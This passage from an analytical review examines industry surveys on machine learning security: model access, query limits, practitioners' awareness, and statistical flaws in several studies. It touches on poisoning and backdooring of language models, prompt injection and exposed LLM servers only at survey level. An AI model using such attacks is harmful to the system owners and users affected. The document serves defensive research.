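A company's use of a public model can also help attackers with evasion. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners guard their parameters. The survey's 4.1% fits that view. But if a company has fine-tuned a public model, only its changes are secret, and an attacker can download the original to use as a substitute model.

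### What attack papers assume

Grosse and colleagues compared their survey results with reviews of the research. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in one review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more. The share was also 10% to 30% in 20 of 32 backdoor papers. Fewer than 10.7% of survey respondents drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Most of those who answered used no public data, less than 10%, or a much larger share.

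The questionnaire may explain part of this gap. As printed, its answer options jump from 10–15% to 25–50%, so someone whose data was 20% public had no correct option to choose. The comparison also makes the poisoning papers' assumptions look more realistic than they are, because one attacker rarely controls all the public data that a company uses. For large language models, the percentage may be the wrong measure, since 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested in the October 2025 study.

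The same comparison for queries looks like this:

| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Extraction papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

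The remaining 19.1% of respondents gave no answer. Researchers concentrate on attacks that need 100 to 100,000 queries, while companies mostly allow none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume attackers have too much access and should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

This mismatch matters less than it first appears, because an attacker with unlimited queries can also carry out an attack that needs 500. Adding up the rows, an attack that needs 100,000 queries fits about 17% of the systems, and one that needs 100 fits about 29%. So cutting the number of queries a thousandfold would less than double the number of systems within reach. Cutting it to well below 100 could help more, since up to 44% of respondents allowed at least a few queries.

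The "none" row is also uncertain. The lowest option in the printed questionnaire is "<10", so some of the 36.5% may allow a few queries. That would be useless for extraction but enough for an attacker who has prepared adversarial examples on another model. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of models that outsiders could not query as 48.1%. The question also asked about the model's whole lifetime, whereas many services set daily limits. A respondent thinking of a daily limit of 50 queries could have ticked the wrong box, since that limit allows over 18,000 queries a year.

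### From access to a successful attack

A system can meet every condition for an attack and still be in little danger if attackers have nothing to gain. An app that names mushrooms from photographs may accept unlimited queries from anybody, but a user gains nothing by making it misname his own mushroom. An attacker with the same access to the insurer's model could gain a payout.

The attack also has to work. Just over half of the respondents used inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than a photograph has. With fewer features, small changes add up to less, so an attacker might need changes large enough for somebody to notice. The survey asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100. The answers had a mean of 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, much as if respondents had answered at random. Grosse and colleagues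 left the question out of their analysis.

An attacker needs some way to reach a model to affect it, but may need less access than the table suggests. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders send inputs but showed them no outputs, and adversarial examples made on a different model could still work against those respondents' models. Some attack papers assume far more access than an outsider would have. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines an attack on a healthcare detection model and finds that it would require help from technical staff, such as the IT department. Someone with that help could bypass the model altogether.

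### The margin of error

Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6%. The usual formula for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share that gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With *n* = 271 and *p* = 0.5, which gives the widest margin, the result is 0.06. For a share of 4.1% it is about 2.4 percentage points.

The formula assumes a random sample, in which every practitioner has the same chance of taking part. Personal contacts and volunteers from Slack groups are not a random sample, and one of those groups was for people interested in machine learning security. Suppose half of all systems are open to queries, but people with closed systems are half as likely to answer as people with open ones. Two-thirds of the systems in the survey would then be open, and increasing the number of respondents from 271 to 27,000 would not correct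 the error.

The sample resembled that of a large Kaggle survey of data scientists in gender and age. This is some reassurance, but samples with similar demographics can still differ greatly in who may query the model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards Europe and English speakers. A better sample would probably still show that outsiders can access inputs and outputs far more often than training data or parameters, but the difference between 34.6% and 37.3% is too small to be meaningful.

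### Who keeps systems closed

Grosse and colleagues checked whether people who know about security allow less access, as one might expect. They took eight features of each project, such as access to the parameters, the number of queries allowed and the share of public training data. They tested each for a correlation with seven background factors, including company size and years of experience in AI, in security and in AI security, for a total of 56 tests.

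At the customary threshold of 0.05, each test of two unrelated things has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 56 such tests would produce 2.8 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the 56 tests at 5% or less.

Four correlations passed the significance threshold, all modest (−0.23 to −0.34). Respondents with more AI experience, and those whose projects were closer to or longer in production, took less of their training data and deployment data from public sources. (The paper prints the smallest *p*-value beside one of the weaker correlations, so it has probably swapped two values, but both correlations pass either way.) Experience in security or in AI security predicted none of the eight features.

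A correlation of −0.23 was only just significant, so the tests could easily have missed a weaker link between security experience and access, though a strong one is unlikely. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. That is plausible, since a company that sells predictions has to accept queries whatever its engineers know about attacks.

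### Measurements since 2023

The survey left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, and such work has since become far more common. These products are designed to let anyone with an account send inputs and see outputs. No later study seems to have repeated the survey's questions about access, but several have measured parts of the more recent situation.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the agents in the survey, 86 were in production or on trial. About 52% mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used an off-the-shelf model without further training. These teams have no training set of their own for an attacker to poison, but they depend on whatever data their supplier used.

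Limiting a system to employees gives less protection against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to be a user. Of the about 29 agents for which Pan and colleagues have answers, 69% retrieved confidential data, 65.5% took live input from users and 34.5% retrieved public data. An agent that combines confidential data with an outsider's text meets two of Willison's three conditions for a leak. Based on the published percentages, anywhere from one to ten of the 29 could combine confidential with public data. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

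In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected systems and counted 320,102 public-facing services in April 2025. About 29,000 of these were general programming tools that need not involve a language model. Nearly half of all the services (155,423) were copies of Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer or server and has no built-in authentication.

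Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, contacted addresses directly every day for a year and found far fewer servers. On 25 April 2025, five days after the search engine count, 16,821 Ollama servers answered, the most on any day. The search engine probably still listed many addresses whose servers had gone or moved, though a scan from a single location can also miss some. The direct scan found 152,137 different addresses over the year, and 26.4% of them appeared on only one day. The daily number grew from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. Neither study can give the share of Ollama installations that is exposed, because nobody knows how many exist. Most models on such servers are free to download, so an attacker has little reason to extract them, but may be able to use the owner's computing power or delete the models.

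Studies of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) do report what share of the systems they counted is exposed. MCP is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data, and an MCP server is the program that offers the tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one, meant for a company's internal use, gave strangers access to over 5,000 records, including customers' names and addresses.

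Two other studies report very different percentages because they measured different things. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another. A server without OAuth may still require a key. Measured this way, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be about 70%. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57%. Source code doesn't show whether anyone has put a server on the internet, so this percentage doesn't indicate what share of live servers are open.

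Servers that do require authentication may still let attackers in. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. They could test only servers that let new programs register automatically and were not behind strict company controls, so better-guarded servers may have fewer flaws.

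## What early studies found about practitioners' view of the threat

Three studies from 2020 to 2022 used interviews, a questionnaire and drawings to examine whether practitioners had thought about attacks on the machine learning systems they were responsible for.

### What organisations feared and how prepared they were

The earliest study came from Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

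| Attack | Organisations naming it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model extraction | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including physical adversarial examples and supply chain attacks | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice.

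One extra answer makes little difference to what we can conclude from the table. If organisations were equally likely to name either of two attacks, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. The study therefore gives some reason to think that these organisations feared poisoning (10 answers) more than adversarial examples (2), which most research was about, but hardly any reason to rank poisoning above extraction (6). The question was about damage, so an organisation could name poisoning and still consider it very unlikely. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users abused, made poisoning memorable. One financial company mentioned Tay.

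All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The paper gives two figures for organisations without the right tools, 25 out of 28 in its introduction and 22 out of 25 in its findings. The findings leave out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer, while the introduction probably counts them as lacking tools. Even if all three had the right tools, 22 of the 28 organisations (79%) did not.

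These organisations should have been better prepared than most, since the researchers chose ones with fairly mature machine learning and 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. But the interviewers worked for a company that sells machine learning services, so the organisations were probably reluctant to say they needed no help.

Many security analysts also assumed that the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch could already withstand attacks, reasoning that the large companies that publish these libraries must have tested them. That assumption is sensible for ordinary software, but a machine learning library with no bugs can still train a model that adversarial examples fool.

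### Twelve gaps

All the organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing secure software. Microsoft developed it after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in its web server in 2001. Kumar and colleagues compared these practices with what was available for machine learning and listed 12 gaps.

| Stage | Ordinary software | Machine learning in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
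| Development | A searchable catalogue of known attacks | No equivalent for attacks on models |
| Development | Rules for writing secure code | Little guidance on attacks on models |
| Development | Tools that check code, both before and while it runs | Some tests for running models, hardly any checks before that |
| Development | Logs of important security events | No agreement on which events to log |
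| Development | Detection rules in a format that analysts can share | No shared rules, and little view of what models were doing |
| Deployment | Automatic security tests whenever code changes | Tests for attacks on models not yet part of this routine |
| Deployment | Red teams that attack the system as an outsider would | Hardly tried outside Facebook |
| Deployment | Secure sites where customers can inspect source code | No equivalent for models |
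| Under attack | A public number and severity score for each flaw | No established way to register or score flaws |
| Under attack | Isolation of infected machines | Difficult, because other systems depend on the model |
| Under attack | Known methods of collecting evidence | Unclear whether to examine the model file, the queries or the training data |
| Under attack | Patches | Unclear how to repair a model or check the repair |

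Some of these gaps have narrowed. MITRE's ATLAS now catalogues attacks on AI systems, and EchoLeak received a severity score, as other software flaws do. But repair remains difficult. Microsoft could withdraw Tay, but a manufacturer can't easily withdraw a model already running on its customers' devices. A retrained replacement may also share the old weakness, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

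### Scoring awareness

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, studied how much individual practitioners knew and what influenced their knowledge. In a pilot study, they asked people to describe threats and defences in their own words, then used the answers to compile a list of four attacks and 14 defences. The main survey ran online from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students.

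Respondents read a short explanation of each item and said whether they were unfamiliar with it, familiar with it, or had put it into practice. The researchers combined the answers using factor analysis. This method assumes that answers go together because one quantity that nobody can measure directly, here awareness, influences all of them:

answer to item *i* = *λᵢ* × awareness + other influences

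The loading *λᵢ* measures how strongly an item is related to awareness. A single factor explained 34% of the variation in the answers. The researchers kept the 13 items with loadings above 0.45 and dropped the other five.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the 13 items belonged together, was 0.86, which is good by the usual convention. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, alpha is roughly *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so 13 items can reach 0.86 with an average correlation of only 0.32. With a correlation that low, somebody could easily know one item and not another, even though the items went together overall.

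The resulting scores ran from −1.55 to 2.21. The researchers rescaled them so that the least aware respondent had 0 and the most aware had 1. The median was then 0.39, with a quarter of respondents scoring below 0.17 and a quarter above 0.52.

Boenisch and colleagues describe awareness as relatively low, but the score can't show that because it only compares respondents with one another. A group of experts would also have scores from 0 to 1. If one more person had taken part and scored 4.0 before rescaling, the median would have dropped from 0.39 to about 0.26, even though the other respondents knew just as much as before.

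The respondents' direct answers are better evidence. About a quarter (24%) had never heard of any of the four attacks: poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation. Up to half had used general measures such as access control, but most did not know of privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew what the survey was about, so practitioners in general may well have known less.

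The score is more useful for comparing groups. It rose with years of work in machine learning (correlation 0.36), and people who developed their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Part of the correlation with experience may arise simply because people with longer careers have had more chances to put a defence into practice. Education and company size made no detectable difference, though a sample of 83 could miss a weak effect.

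Nearly two-thirds of respondents (65%) rated securing their models as important or very important, but those who rated it higher knew hardly any more about it (a correlation of 0.07). The ratings may overstate their concern, since it is easy to say that security matters, especially in a survey about security. Some respondents relied on their suppliers, as Kumar and colleagues had found. Asked how European data protection law had changed their machine learning work, one replied that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

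### Attacks on models and ordinary break-ins

A respondent can tick "familiar" next to poisoning and still have the wrong idea of it. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, looked for such misunderstandings in 15 interviews of about 40 minutes each. Participants described a current project, drew its steps on a digital whiteboard and marked where they saw threats. Only then did the researchers explain evasion, poisoning and membership inference and ask them to add any that applied, in another colour. This order showed what participants thought of unprompted. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online, so the printed year must be wrong.)

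Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on models until the researchers asked. When participants discussed such attacks, they often described ordinary security problems instead. One thought that membership inference would require breaking into the company's computer, although an attacker needs only the model's answers. Another said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although the data came from users, who could upload poisoned data themselves. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python package and drew it that way. Most programmers understand the word in that sense, so the confusion came partly from the researchers' choice of term.

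This confusion can lead to the wrong defence. Access control protects training data that only employees can change, but it doesn't stop customers from uploading poisoned data. To improve quality, some participants had people check the model's output or retrained the model regularly, without realising that this could also make an attack harder.

Participants assumed that ordinary threats such as stolen passwords were real, but seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked in healthcare, could not see what anybody would gain from fooling the company's model. Four considered the problem the responsibility of someone else, such as the client or another team. These doubts may have been justified. The only attacks that Bieringer and colleagues heard of in practice were fraud by ordinary criminals. They exploited gaps in a model or the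 process around it, and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

### Single models and whole workflows

Research papers usually study attacks on a single model, but 11 of the 15 participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, from collecting data to using the results. Six pointed out that a project could contain several models or several such sequences, and five also drew the surrounding business system.

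Practitioners' habit of looking at the whole system is worth keeping, because an attack does harm only through what the rest of the system does with the model's output. Someone studying the model alone would miss defences elsewhere, such as the stricter rule on outgoing requests that would have stopped EchoLeak.

The wider view can also become too vague for engineers to test a system against. When asked to specify a threat, one participant answered "It's like everywhere" and listed internal threats, external threats and interference with communication.

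Thinking in workflows can also make people overconfident, because each step seems to be backed up by another. Suppose an insurer's model misses 50% of edited photographs and its human reviewers miss 20%. If the two fail independently, 10% of the edited photographs get past both. But if every edit that fools the reviewers also fools the model, 20% do. To find out which figure is closer, the insurer has to test the model and the reviewers on the same attacks, including attacks designed for that model. The practitioners' view is therefore better for deciding what to protect, but it relies on measurements from research on single models.

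### What interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to find out what people think and why. On a questionnaire, the participant who trusted Google's cloud and an engineer whose training data never leaves the building might both tick "not concerned about poisoning", though only the engineer has a good reason. Interviews can also reveal that participants understand a word such as "backdoor" differently from the researchers, who can then write better survey questions.

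Fifteen interviews are enough to find most of the common views. If 10% of practitioners hold a view, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen practitioners holds it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). For a view held by 2%, the chance is 26%. Bieringer and colleagues found no new topics after the eighth interview, though that applies only to the kind of people they interviewed. All worked for European companies with fewer than 200 employees, because the two multinationals they approached refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

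The same interviews are weak evidence of how common an idea is among practitioners. Six of the 15 participants (40%) felt insecure about attacks on models. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 68%.

Larger surveys can test whether a pattern from interviews is widespread, but they reveal less about the reasons for it. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the survey of 139 practitioners, reports 21 mentions of attacks on models and 35 of unrelated security problems in answers to a question about machine learning security. Some respondents may have confused the two, but at least one had not and explained that traditional attacks were still the more common problem.

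### Language models and agents

The 2020 ranking is out of date for language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in a list from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Prompt injection was not among the 11 attacks that Kumar and colleagues offered, and evasion, the most similar attack on their list, came near the bottom. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because OWASP's covers only language model applications and relies on a community already interested in their security. Recorded incidents also remain few despite the high concern, so the new ranking is no better a guide than the old one to how often attacks happen.

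Reliance on suppliers has probably grown. Ten of the 28 organisations studied in 2020 used machine learning as a rented service, while 14 of the 20 agent-building teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used an off-the-shelf model without modifying it. Practitioners also still trust the labels on their tools, as Digregorio and colleagues found with Keras's "safe mode".

Security analysts seem warier of language models than their predecessors were of machine learning libraries. They readily use the models for low-risk work but give them little autonomy, because the answers are unreliable and slow to check and the models pose security risks. Anyone can notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but a classifier's weakness to adversarial examples stays hidden until somebody looks for it.

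## Statistical tests of what shapes concern about attacks

*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 people by Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and three colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to explain why some practitioners worry about attacks on their models and others don't. It first appeared in 2022, then in a peer-reviewed journal in 2023. The researchers tested which factors are associated with experience of attack, estimated risk, concern and the number of protective measures a company takes.

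### Recruitment and an invented threat

The researchers first calculated that their regressions needed between 67 and 97 participants, depending on the number of factors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They tried the questionnaire on 11 people, sent it to their own contacts and advertised it on social media. Direct messages worked better than public posts, so they joined Slack groups for practitioners and wrote to members individually.

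One of these groups was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing attacks and defences, whose members presumably know more about attacks than most practitioners. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their field. The respondents therefore probably know and care more about attacks than practitioners in general. They also include 35 academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported. The most common employers were in healthcare (18 respondents) and IT security (15).

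Respondents read short descriptions of poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model extraction, without the attacks' names. The researchers added a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training, as a control for respondents who call every threat relevant. Some respondents did call it relevant, but its average rating across all respondents was far below that of each real attack (*p* < 0.001 in every comparison).

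Respondents could choose one of four ratings, from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", or answer that they didn't know or didn't understand the threat. The published averages cover all 139 people, so the researchers must have turned the last two answers into numbers too. If the ratings run from 1 to 4, as the other averages suggest, the invented threat's average of 0.26 is lower than it would be if everybody had answered "irrelevant", and the answers vary so much that some of the added numbers must be negative. "I don't know" therefore seems to count as less concern than "irrelevant". Some of the gap between the invented threat and the real ones may reflect confusion rather than disbelief. The same coding affects several other results.

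Poisoning received the highest ratings, but this only weakly supports the 2020 interviews, in which more organisations named it than any other attack. Every respondent saw the threats in the same order, with poisoning first, and the average ratings for the real attacks, in that order, were 2.37, 1.99, 1.76, 1.71 and 1.71. In the appendix, the researchers suggest that respondents were getting tired, yet in their discussion of earlier work they treat the result as confirming the 2020 ranking.

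### How many respondents had met an attack

Twenty-four people (17.3%) had experienced at least one "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 17 of them had experienced more than one. They also described the most severe one.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to the model | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as a botnet or the theft of computing power | 4 |
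| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning. In the most detailed case, which involved poisoning, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The other poisoning case was a vague reference to systems retrained to give false outputs. In one evasion case, job seekers used spam to improve their chances. The remaining two cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without these two, the share falls to 2.2%.

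Even in a random sample, 3.6% could differ from the true share of practitioners who have met such an attack. A true share *p* is compatible with the survey if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

|0.036 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/139)

At *p* = 1.5%, both sides of the inequality are about 2 percentage points, and at *p* = 8.1%, both are about 4.5 points. Every value in between satisfies the inequality, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 8.1%.

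The vague descriptions add at least as much uncertainty. If all nine unclassifiable answers were attacks on models, the share would be 10%. Respondents also described only their most severe incident, so those with several may have left out an attack on a model. Answering a later question, one respondent mentioned users who tested which comments triggered spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned to help others get past them. That looks like evasion, but it is not among the five cases.

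Of the respondents, 17.2% rated the risk of an attack on their own systems in the next 12 months as high or very high, and 49.6% rated it as low or very low. The researchers found no significant link between this rating and whether respondents had encountered a circumvention.

### The two main tests

The researchers used methods that rely only on the order of the answers. Averaging the answers would mean assuming that the step from "irrelevant" to "not very relevant" is as large as the step from "relevant" to "very relevant", and nobody knows whether it is.

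The Mann-Whitney U test compares two groups. Suppose three people who have taken a course on attacks rate their concern at 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and three who haven't rate theirs at 2, 4 and 6. Pairing each person from one group with each person from the other gives nine pairs. The person who took the course is more concerned in eight of them, so *U* = 8. If the groups did not differ, *U* would be 4.5 on average. There are 20 ways to divide six ratings into two groups of three, and four of them give a split of 8 to 1 or more in either direction. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no real difference, is 4/20 = 0.2. Even a split of 9 to 0 would give *p* = 0.1, so two groups of three can never give a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

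Ordinal regression predicts an ordered outcome, such as a company's number of protective measures, from several factors at once. In a common version, each factor multiplies the odds of reaching any given number by a fixed amount. Suppose each further stage of a company's progress with AI multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a company at one stage has a 50% chance of having at least three measures (odds of 1 to 1), a company at the next stage has a 60% chance (1.5 to 1). If the chance of having at least five measures is 20% at the earlier stage (1 to 4), it is about 27% at the next (1.5 to 4). The regression finds the multipliers that best fit the answers. A small *p*-value means that a multiplier at least this far from 1 would be unlikely if the factor made no difference.

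### Predictors of attacks and of defences

None of the tested factors predicted whether a respondent had encountered a circumvention. The *p*-values were 0.9 for company size, 0.19 for AI maturity (from evaluating uses of AI to having had models in production for years) and 0.17 for the respondent's education. Working in healthcare or IT security made no significant difference either.

These tests do not show that all companies are equally likely to suffer an attack. If attackers had hit 10% of small companies and 20% of large ones, a survey with about 70 respondents from each group would miss the difference about six times in ten. The outcome was also a poor measure of attacks on machine learning. At most 14 of the 24 circumventions were such attacks, even counting every unclear answer, so including botnets and data breaches could hide a factor that attracts attacks on machine learning.

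The survey was better at predicting how many defences an organisation used. Respondents ticked which of seven measures their organisation had in place: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. They ticked more if they had encountered a circumvention (*p* = 0.012), if they estimated a higher risk (*p* = 0.013) or if their AI maturity was higher (*p* = 0.004). Company size made no visible difference (*p* = 0.87).

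With four factors in the regression, the Bonferroni correction described earlier would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125. Only experience of attack would then be significant, and not estimated risk, although the evidence for the two is practically the same.

One explanation is that organisations add defences after an attack or when they expect one. But security testing and incident response also help a company discover attacks, so companies with more measures may notice more of them. The count of measures is also crude, because a company that has written guidelines and documentation scores two, while one that relies entirely on thorough security testing scores one.

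### Security firms and trained respondents

The researchers expected healthcare workers, who handle sensitive records, to be more concerned about membership inference than other respondents, but found no significant difference (*p* = 0.7). Respondents from IT security firms did rate some attacks higher. The right-hand column of the table shows the published *U* divided by the number of pairs, with ties counting as half.

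| Attack | *p* | Share of pairs in which the security firm's respondent was more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.002 | 74% |
| Evasion | 0.02 | 68% |
| Membership inference | 0.026 | 67% |
| Poisoning | 0.06 | 65% |
| Model extraction | 0.42 | 56% |

The researchers counted backdoors, evasion and membership inference as significant. Correcting for five attacks lowers the significance threshold to 0.01, and only backdoors remain significant. Correcting for all of the roughly 60 tests in the appendix would rule out backdoors too, but that seems too strict because most of those tests address other questions. All five shares are above 50%, so people in security firms probably are somewhat more concerned. The sample includes only 15 of them, however, so it is hard to say which attacks they are more concerned about.

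Estimated risk predicted concern about poisoning (*p* = 0.002) and evasion (*p* = 0.003). Having encountered a circumvention did not predict concern about any attack, perhaps because many of the circumventions had nothing to do with the model.

The survey's most consistent finding is that the 40 respondents who had taken a lecture or an intensive course on adversarial machine learning rated all five attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did. In pairs made up of one respondent from each group, the one with training was more concerned 62% to 65% of the time, depending on the attack. The results for evasion and membership inference pass the corrected significance threshold of 0.01, but the result for model extraction (*p* = 0.02) does not. The appendix gives a rounded 0.01 for poisoning and backdoors, so those results could fall on either side of the threshold. Respondents with training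 did not rate the invented threat significantly higher (*p* = 0.33), which suggests that the training had not simply made them wary of anything described as an attack.

The treatment of "I don't know" may have inflated this result. Suppose everyone who gives a rating chooses 3 and "I don't know" counts as −1. If one in ten people with training doesn't know, that group's average is 2.6. If four in ten of the others don't know, their average is 1.4, even though everyone with an opinion is equally concerned. The Mann-Whitney test would also detect this difference, because it ranks −1 below every rating. The survey's actual averages for evasion were 2.65 and 1.73. Repeating the test with only those who gave a rating would show how much of the gap reflects a difference in concern.

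Even if training and concern are linked, the cause is unclear. Training may make people worry, but worried people may also seek out training, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who works on fraud detection may also have more reason to worry and more opportunity to learn.

Trained respondents also reported more protective measures, on average 3.45 compared with 2.72. The main text gives *p* = 0.0024 for this difference, but the appendix gives 0.05. The printed *U* of 2,403 for groups of 40 and 99 corresponds to about 0.05, so the appendix is almost certainly right, which makes the evidence borderline.

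### Gender and job roles

In the introduction, the researchers say that women rated two of the five attacks as significantly less relevant than men did, but the results section mentions only model extraction (*p* = 0.021). The appendix reports the other difference, for backdoors, with a *p*-value that rounds to zero. The researchers left backdoors out of much of their discussion because these attacks resemble poisoning, so the main text omits the only difference that remains significant after correcting for five attacks.

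Even the difference for backdoors may reflect uncertainty about the description rather than a lack of concern. The average rating among the 20 women was 0.55, which is below the value of "irrelevant", so several of them must have given no rating.

The researchers also compared 48 respondents in "technical" roles with 91 in "non-technical" ones and found no significant difference in experience of attack, estimated risk or concern. These labels appear to be swapped, because 90 people (64.7% of the sample) were machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers or data scientists, so 91 could not have been non-technical. Correcting the labels does not change the overall finding, but it matters to anyone quoting the averages, because the group of 48 reported more circumventions per person (0.81 compared with 0.34).

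### A study of 12 professionals

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) also looked for a link between background and concern in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They surveyed 12 professionals they had recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni network. They reported that concern was linked to experience in security, education in security and education in privacy, but not to a background in machine learning. They measured concern by how relevant people thought security was to machine learning, but someone can consider it extremely relevant without fearing any particular attack.

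The claimed links don't survive a check of the arithmetic. These are the answers for education in security:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of each possible table if education made no difference. The observed table has a probability of 28/792, or 0.035, which Kakkad and colleagues treated as the *p*-value. But a *p*-value must also include the probabilities of all other tables that are no more probable than the observed one, which brings the total to 57/792, or 0.07.

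Done correctly, the test gives *p* = 0.80 for experience in security and 0.73 for education in privacy, so none of the three links is significant. The published 0.001 for privacy also contains a calculation error. The table doesn't fit the claimed direction well either, since only one of the seven people with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the other five.

Even if the calculations had been correct, the sample was too small for the tests to be informative. If six of the seven people with a security background were concerned and only one of the five without one was, the *p*-value would still be 0.07.

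Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether knowledge causes concern, because the same people answered questions before and after a lesson. Fifteen students attempted two hacking exercises, and none solved the one that involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But the students were security enthusiasts, there was no comparison group, and they answered straight after the exercises, so the change may have been small or brief.

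### The reasons respondents gave

Respondents in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* also explained their ratings in their own words. Two of the researchers sorted the explanations into categories and counted those they agreed on. The table shows some of the most common explanations, again leaving out backdoors.

| Attack | Reasons for calling it relevant | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
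|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Applies to their use of AI (10), harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14), doesn't apply to their use (9), attackers unlikely to try (8) |
| Evasion | Harms the model's performance (11), leads to wrong decisions (4) | Outsiders can't reach the inputs (11), doesn't apply to their use (10), attackers unlikely to try (7) |
| Membership inference | Leaks data (21), breaks regulations (3) | Doesn't apply to their use (10), data not sensitive (9) |
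| Model extraction | Loss of intellectual property (8), helps competitors (5) | Doesn't apply to their use (13), outsiders can't query the model (7) |

Respondents' worries differ by attack. Worries about model extraction are largely commercial, and one respondent cited the cost of training large networks. One respondent worried about poisoning because "wrong models imply wrong decisions". A few people feared that poisoning or evasion would make a model biased.

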